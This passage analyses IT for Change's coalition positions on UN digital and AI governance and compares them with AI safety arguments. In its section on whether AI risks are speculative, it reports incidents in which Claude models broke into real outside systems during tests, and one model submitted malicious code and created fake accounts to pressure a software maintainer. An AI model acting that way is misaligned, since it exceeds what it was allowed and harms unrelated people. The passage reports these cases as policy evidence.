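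The coalition had in fact made the kind of proposal the engineers feared. In its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked for the International Telecommunication Regulations, a UN treaty, to replace voluntary guidance with binding standards for "network-data technologies", for example on interoperability and security. It also wanted to move ICANN out of US jurisdiction and give it an international status like that of the Red Cross. Governments adopted neither idea in the Compact, but an engineer who had read the submission would have had good reason to worry about the coalition's aims for the process.

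The coalition's argument is stronger on economic power than on technical standards. Anyone may join an open standards group, but a large company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting for years, while a ministry in a poor country may struggle to send one person. Open standards also do little to stop a company from dominating what people build with them. Email works on open standards, yet a few firms handle much of the world's mail. A body that works by consensus also cannot fine a company, break it up or make it pay tax.

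Appelquist and colleagues concede that technical architecture cannot by itself deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that governments need to act on many abuses. The two sides could therefore agree that engineers should run the protocols while governments regulate companies. They would still have to decide who makes rules that fall into both areas. A ban on scanning encrypted messages, for example, protects a human right and also determines what software may do. The engineers would have less reason to worry about a UN body if its charter let it make rules on tax and competition but not on protocols. The coalition's concern would also be weaker if voluntary bodies had some record of making large companies accept rules that cost them money.

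IT for Change's magazine, Bot Populi, wrote in *The imperatives of digital governance today* (2024) that Cerf was "backtracking" when he endorsed the third revision of the Compact on 19 August, a few days after the rejoinder. Cerf did write that there was "much to support" in that draft, in a letter with Carol Roach for the Internet Governance Forum (2024). But the text had changed by then, and he and Roach specifically praised its statement that internet governance must involve all stakeholders. They also objected to four paragraphs that might set up a separate UN track for digital policy. Cerf signed this letter as chair of the Forum's leadership panel, whereas he had signed the July letter in a personal capacity. The letter with Roach mentioned neither the July letter nor the rejoinder, so the only evidence that Cerf had retreated is IT for Change's own claim.

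### What governments would do, and what would limit them

IT for Change's alternative goes back to the 2005 Tunis summit, where governments promised "enhanced cooperation", a process for handling internet policy as equals. IT for Change reads this as a promise of something separate from the Internet Governance Forum, which is only for discussion. Two UN working groups failed to agree on what the promise required. In their South Centre paper, Gurumurthy and her colleagues blame the United States and its digital companies, which they say blocked every attempt to move forward.

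The model gives governments the final say on public policy and civil society a large part in shaping it. Companies could be heard but would not have the same standing as states. IT for Change doesn't want the same arrangement for every subject. The Bot Populi critique of the fourth revision argues that each issue needs its own rules on who counts as a stakeholder and how officials weigh competing interests. This is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is who decides which groups speak for the public. A government that dislikes its critics will want to choose friendlier groups.

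The coalition does accept limits on states. Its 2023 submission asked for a binding right to encryption and said that any state requirement for general scanning of messages on people's devices would disproportionately violate privacy. Welfare agencies would have to show that their profiling of claimants is necessary and proportionate. An independent agency would review official orders to take down content, and the law would protect digital news media from political interference and surveillance. The coalition would also separate the regulators who protect personal data from the bodies that manage shared data, so that no office both benefits from using the data and polices its use.

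One proposal in the same document is hard to reconcile with these limits. The coalition wanted the independent agency to build a public AI content moderation system as the regulatory tool for all public and private digital media services in a country. Its standards would be open to scrutiny, and the public would help set them. But a government that took over the agency could suppress a subject on every service at once, whereas today it has to pressure each company separately. A safer version would let several systems compete and have the agency audit them.

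All of this depends on agencies and courts that can refuse a government's orders. If a country has them, IT for Change's model could be better than leaving the rules to companies, but otherwise more state power may simply mean more censorship. A UN treaty would do little about that unless another body could enforce it against the state.

### The money question returns

The UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, in 2025, gave IT for Change another chance to campaign on both finance and enhanced cooperation. In *No digital justice without fiscal justice*, the Global Digital Justice Forum again called for a digital development tax and argued that companies which had profited for decades from a free and open internet should help connect the people still offline. In October the coalition sent negotiators paragraph-by-paragraph suggestions for wording in its comments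 on the *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025).

Governments adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. According to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, ITU is to set up an internal task force on funding, which will report in 2027 to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Global Partners Digital (2025), a British group that follows these negotiations, calls the result a compromise. The task force will study gaps in finance and recommend ways to strengthen it, so the tax could come back, but governments have not yet committed any money.

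On AI, the G77 group of developing countries wanted stronger commitments on skills and technology transfer. The EU and others preferred to keep to the Compact's existing text, and Global Partners Digital judges that they largely prevailed. The review also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Afnic, which runs France's internet domain, welcomed this but noted that the Forum's methods and funding still need work. IT for Change had asked for a better-funded and more representative Forum, but never as a substitute for a place where governments make decisions.

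### Inside the data working group

The Compact's working group on data governance gives IT for Change its most direct route into UN rule-making. According to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, the group has 27 state and 27 non-state members. Gurumurthy is one of the non-state members. The even split resembles the "equal footing" that her coalition rejects. But the coalition's complaint was always about companies taking part, and she could not have been a member of a body made up only of governments.

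An official UNCTAD meeting summary gives rare outside evidence of Gurumurthy's work in the group. When members discussed the group's terms of reference, she and the Gambia asked for explicit mention of data stewardship, sovereignty and remedies for unequal power. Others preferred a practical focus on making different countries' systems work together. Another speaker, Anthony Wong, said the group had no authority to amend the mandate in the Compact.

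The group's four tracks of work cover the four subjects listed in the Compact: basic principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows. None of the phrases that Gurumurthy and the Gambia wanted became a track. In January 2026, she tried to bring in their substance another way, urging the group in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (Gurumurthy, 2026) to connect the four discussions. The case for this is fairly strong, because a rule that lets data leave a country affects how much that country can later claim from its use.

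The group must give the General Assembly a progress report at the session that opened in September 2026. No member can veto it, according to Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025), and where members disagree the group records their different views. This makes it easier for Gurumurthy to get her position into the report, but harder to tell whether governments accept it. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a sentence from the first draft on why AI and data need coordinated rules. The group was still preparing the report at its seventh meeting in September, and the UN timetable set an eighth for 4 and 5 November. The final wording on benefit-sharing will be a good test of Gurumurthy's influence. A recommendation that specifies who must share what with whom would be a real gain for her side, while a call for further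 study would leave the issue much where the Compact left it.

### The first Global Dialogue, and a divided vote

The Compact also led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government can take part, whereas many earlier AI summits were by invitation. But the Dialogue cannot make binding rules, so it meets only half of the coalition's 2023 demand for a UN body on digital policy.

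The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued their joint statement in July, before the meeting. The statement's main demands largely repeated those of the Compact campaign. The two coalitions looked to the proposed UN treaty, rather than the Dialogue, for binding rules on corporations, which was realistic because the Dialogue could decide so little.

Governments remain split over how large a role the UN should have. On 25 November 2026, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. This is far milder than anything IT for Change has proposed, but the United States and the European Union still objected. Fewer than half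 of the participating governments voted in favour, and a binding treaty would be much harder to win because it would also need ratification by the countries where the largest AI companies are based.

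## Its position on AI safety, and how safety researchers answer

Like IT for Change, many people who work on AI safety want binding rules for AI, but for different reasons. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including through misuse or loss of human control. Much of the field focuses on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Part of it deals with existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. IT for Change distrusts this emphasis, but its coalition now asks for several of the same rules.

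### Five texts, from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, IT for Change responded to the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI. It wanted the body to treat concentrated ownership of AI as a risk in itself, and it denied that people need technical expertise to judge what AI does to society. Much of what IT for Change studies can be judged without that expertise. A woman in Mysuru who lost her pension after the state automated its checks would not need to understand the software to know what it had done to her. But nobody could learn from her experience whether a model would help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

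Two years later, around the time of the New Delhi summit, Kalia (2026) interviewed Gurumurthy and Chami by email for *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*. They urged civil society to reject "long-termism", which they defined as "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". Few safety researchers hold that view, since people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe presumably think they can avoid it. Philosophers use the word to mean that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in present decisions, and Gurumurthy and Chami themselves listed the rights of future generations among the principles that should guide AI governance. They also worried, as most safety researchers do, about the adoption of agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, by banks and welfare offices. Attackers could use such systems to hold public services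 "under siege". Gurumurthy and Chami wanted a discussion of red lines for deploying agentic AI.

The April 2026 brief on baselines is the most hostile to the AI safety field. Shobhit S. and Sanjay wrote that the emphasis on AI safety limits governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and neglects structural inequality. Their red lines would keep AI out of autonomous weapons and any use of force that removes human accountability. They proposed no red lines for loss of control over AI or for AI help with biological weapons.

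In its 7 May submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum listed seven priorities and explained four, beginning with "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The coalition cited the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, for rapidly growing evidence of harm, and concluded that voluntary safety commitments had failed. It called for a precautionary approach, acting to prevent serious harm before the risk is fully proven. An independent mechanism would assess high-risk systems before deployment and audit them afterwards. But the coalition complained that a pro-industry approach dominates debates on safety.

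The Forum and four other coalitions went further in July, after the first UN Dialogue on AI. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked for bans or moratoria on systems and uses including mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, as well as AI that would "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They also defined safety more broadly than usual. They described sexual deepfakes made without consent as safety failures in their own right, and wanted assessments of a system's effects on women before its release.

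Differences between authors and occasions explain the apparent shift toward AI safety across these texts better than a gradual conversion does. The May submission came only weeks after the brief. Two staff members wrote the brief, whereas a coalition wrote the submission under headings chosen by the UN. Five coalitions then had to agree on the July text. Its passage on baselines follows the April brief almost word for word, so IT for Change's ideas clearly reached the drafters. The demand on weapons of mass destruction has no counterpart among the brief's red lines and may have come from another coalition. Still, the Forum endorsed it, and IT for Change is one of the Forum's leading members.

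### From Bletchley to New Delhi

IT for Change wrote as governments were losing interest in safety. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and others acknowledged concerns about loss of control in a joint declaration, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models that exceeded their thresholds for intolerable risk. The organisers then dropped "safety" from the title, holding an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

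Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, see the Indian summit as continuing a move "away from governance and safety toward innovation". Attendance grew from about 100 at Bletchley to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, but they report that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the big technology executives attended. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India disputes that New Delhi left frontier risks behind, and points to the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. Researchers also launched a Global South network on trustworthy AI at the summit. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab warned that AI is spreading quickly through critical sectors in countries whose institutions have little capacity to manage it (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

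Bot Populi, IT for Change's magazine, regretted the AI summits' shift away from safety. *AI regulation talk*, an essay it published in the months after the New Delhi summit, argues that by Seoul "the safety debate had shrunk" to malicious use and thresholds for severe risk, and that governments had stopped discussing their own duty of care. The essay exaggerates in places. It claims that the Bletchley summit agreed to presume models dangerous until proven safe, but the declaration that governments signed there contains no such rule. It also says the Seoul pledges "did not see the light of day", although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published frameworks. A fairer complaint is that each company chose its own thresholds and can change them.

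In New Delhi, IT for Change worked mostly at the edges of the official programme. It reports joining consultations with three of the summit's seven working groups. These covered human capital, resilience and efficiency, and access to AI resources, but not safe and trusted AI.

Gurumurthy did speak about red lines inside the summit. On 18 February, the day of the baselines roundtable, she joined Brazilian and Swiss foreign ministry officials on a panel organised by the Ada Lovelace Institute. IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* describes the panel's subject as unacceptable risks and harms "across the AI value chain", the wider sense of red line that the organisation prefers. The Indian research and advocacy group CUTS reported in *THE TALK* (2026) that speakers contrasted firm limits against catastrophe with the harder task of controlling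 gradual harms, such as manipulation and the erosion of democracy. They agreed that red lines must be measurable, and that work through the UN should continue even if a single treaty remains distant. CUTS does not attribute these views to individual speakers. Measurability is a hard standard for IT for Change to meet, because some of its red lines, such as the one against market structures that "entrench concentration", have no agreed measure.

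### Does talk of extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Shobhit S. and Sanjay write that safety gets attention at the expense of inequality, a claim that researchers can test. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a more careful version of the argument. It does not dismiss existential risk, but it objects when wealthy groups in the North rank that risk above everything else, and it asks whose livelihood is at stake in that fear.

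The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

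The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose by 0.18 points. The one result that favours the critics came from the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

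This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose which to work on. Nobody in the samples came from the Global South, and reading five headlines is very different from years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction between readers and institutions, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

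Bletchley is the critics' best example. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth with harms to society. The British organisers defended this choice by saying other forums already covered bias and disinformation. But only days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered advanced models as well as discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. An early review of policy, web searches and grants in 2023 also found little sign that one concern was displacing the other, though its evidence was weak and is now old.

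After governments moved on from extreme risk, trade and investment took up the space at the later summits. Alanoca and Okolo found that sessions on solidarity and societal impact, never central to the summits, had been pushed further aside. If extreme risk had been crowding out labour and inequality, those subjects should have gained ground. Other causes were also at work, including the change of government in Washington, but the experience suggests that commercial ambition is the main thing drawing attention away from IT for Change's concerns. Critics also argue that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried about catastrophe.

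### Are the risks speculative?

The word "speculative" covers dangers with very different amounts of evidence. Human extinction from AI remains a forecast, but models have already attacked outsiders against their developers' wishes. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

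In a July 2026 incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

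The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and left its internet access on, so the case doesn't measure the risk in ordinary use. A break-in is also far less serious than a catastrophe. But the incidents make it hard to call loss of control merely speculative. They also give some support to IT for Change's position, because human carelessness contributed to them and rules on testing and liability could make such carelessness rarer. Such rules would need to cover independent assessors too, since one of the incidents happened during a government test.

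The coalition's own precautionary principle also weakens the objection, because precaution is meant for harms that nobody can yet prove. Someone who applies it to groundwater and welfare algorithms needs a reason not to apply it to dangerous models. IT for Change could reply that precaution requires some credible evidence, and that many predictions of catastrophe have none. That standard is reasonable, but it requires judging each risk separately.

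### What developing countries have at stake

Critics often complain that extinction is a rich country's worry. Chinasa Okolo offered a milder criticism at a Brookings (2025) webinar, saying that AI safety often favours Western perspectives and technical risk and neglects wider harms. She was launching a project to broaden the field.

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries have more to fear from advanced systems because they have fewer defences. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, deeper cultural subordination, and AI that acts against human values, possibly causing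 human extinction.

Many developing countries grew by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in call centres and IT services. Abungu and colleagues argue that AI lets foreign companies automate the service work and bring it home, and that better robots could then do the same to manufacturing. The developing countries lose export income and bargaining power, while the profits go to the technology's owners. IT for Change would accept most of this, and the first five dangers on the list are close to its own concerns. Abungu and colleagues differ mainly in adding the sixth and in saying that general concern about AI "will not suffice". They want people who care about the Global South to influence how companies develop the most advanced systems.

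The argument depends on forecasts about automation, and cheap AI could also help a small firm in Nairobi or Mysuru compete. Few developing countries have much leverage over a laboratory in California. But the point about defences holds even if the economic forecast is wrong. Suppose a state government lets AI agents process pensions and an attacker takes control of them. A rich country may have spare staff and backup systems, but in rural Karnataka a few women at a village information centre might have to sort out thousands of missing payments. Owning the model would not by itself prevent this, and a country that owned no AI could still suffer from an engineered virus.

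### Common ground and its limits

Some organisations already work with both camps. The Future Society, a partner in IT for Change's baselines roundtable, helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. That campaign asks governments for enforceable limits on AI applications, capabilities and behaviours, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). IT for Change would add limits on the conditions under which companies build AI systems.

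The overlap now extends to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed laws for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The table compares his plan with what the Forum and its partners had asked for earlier that year.

| | The Forum and its partners, May and July 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Mandatory risk assessment and later audits, through an independent mechanism | Mandatory risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories |
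| Power to stop | Bans or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks | Government power to block risky training |
| Pace | Precaution as the starting point for all AI | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next, but no general pause |

None of Amodei's measures in the table changes who owns the chips or how much a data labeller earns. IT for Change and its coalition wrote their texts before his plan appeared, so any account of their response is an inference. They would probably welcome a company head's support for binding rules and ask why his measures leave out chip ownership and data labellers' pay.

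A deeper disagreement concerns access. Suppose a publicly funded centre in Nairobi, part of the "CERN for AI" that the coalition wants, trains a model to design vaccines and publishes it for any laboratory to use. If the model could also help to design a pathogen, nobody could recall it. The July read-out would support a ban. But the April brief has a red line against exclusive control of important AI inputs where that control keeps newcomers out, and strict licensing could cross that line. The conflict hardly arises for most of the small, single-purpose models that IT for Change favours, such as a Kannada speech tool, because they would not help anyone make a biological weapon. It becomes serious when a public network tries to match the leading companies. Giving vetted researchers access to the riskiest models would help, provided that developing countries had a say in the vetting.

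The other disagreement is about who gains from regulation. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". This is when an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. IT for Change has long suspected large companies of this, but it wants more regulation, whereas Sacks was attacking a proposal for binding rules.

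The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not justify leaving the laboratories unregulated. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would put most of the cost on the largest companies, including Amodei's. They would become a barrier if the threshold were low enough to cover universities and small firms, or if the big companies chose their own evaluators. IT for Change's baselines carry a similar risk, because Google can trace the water and labour that go into a model more easily than a start-up in Bengaluru can. A size threshold would help here too, but it could exempt the small contractors who treat data labellers worst, unless the company that hired them were jointly liable.
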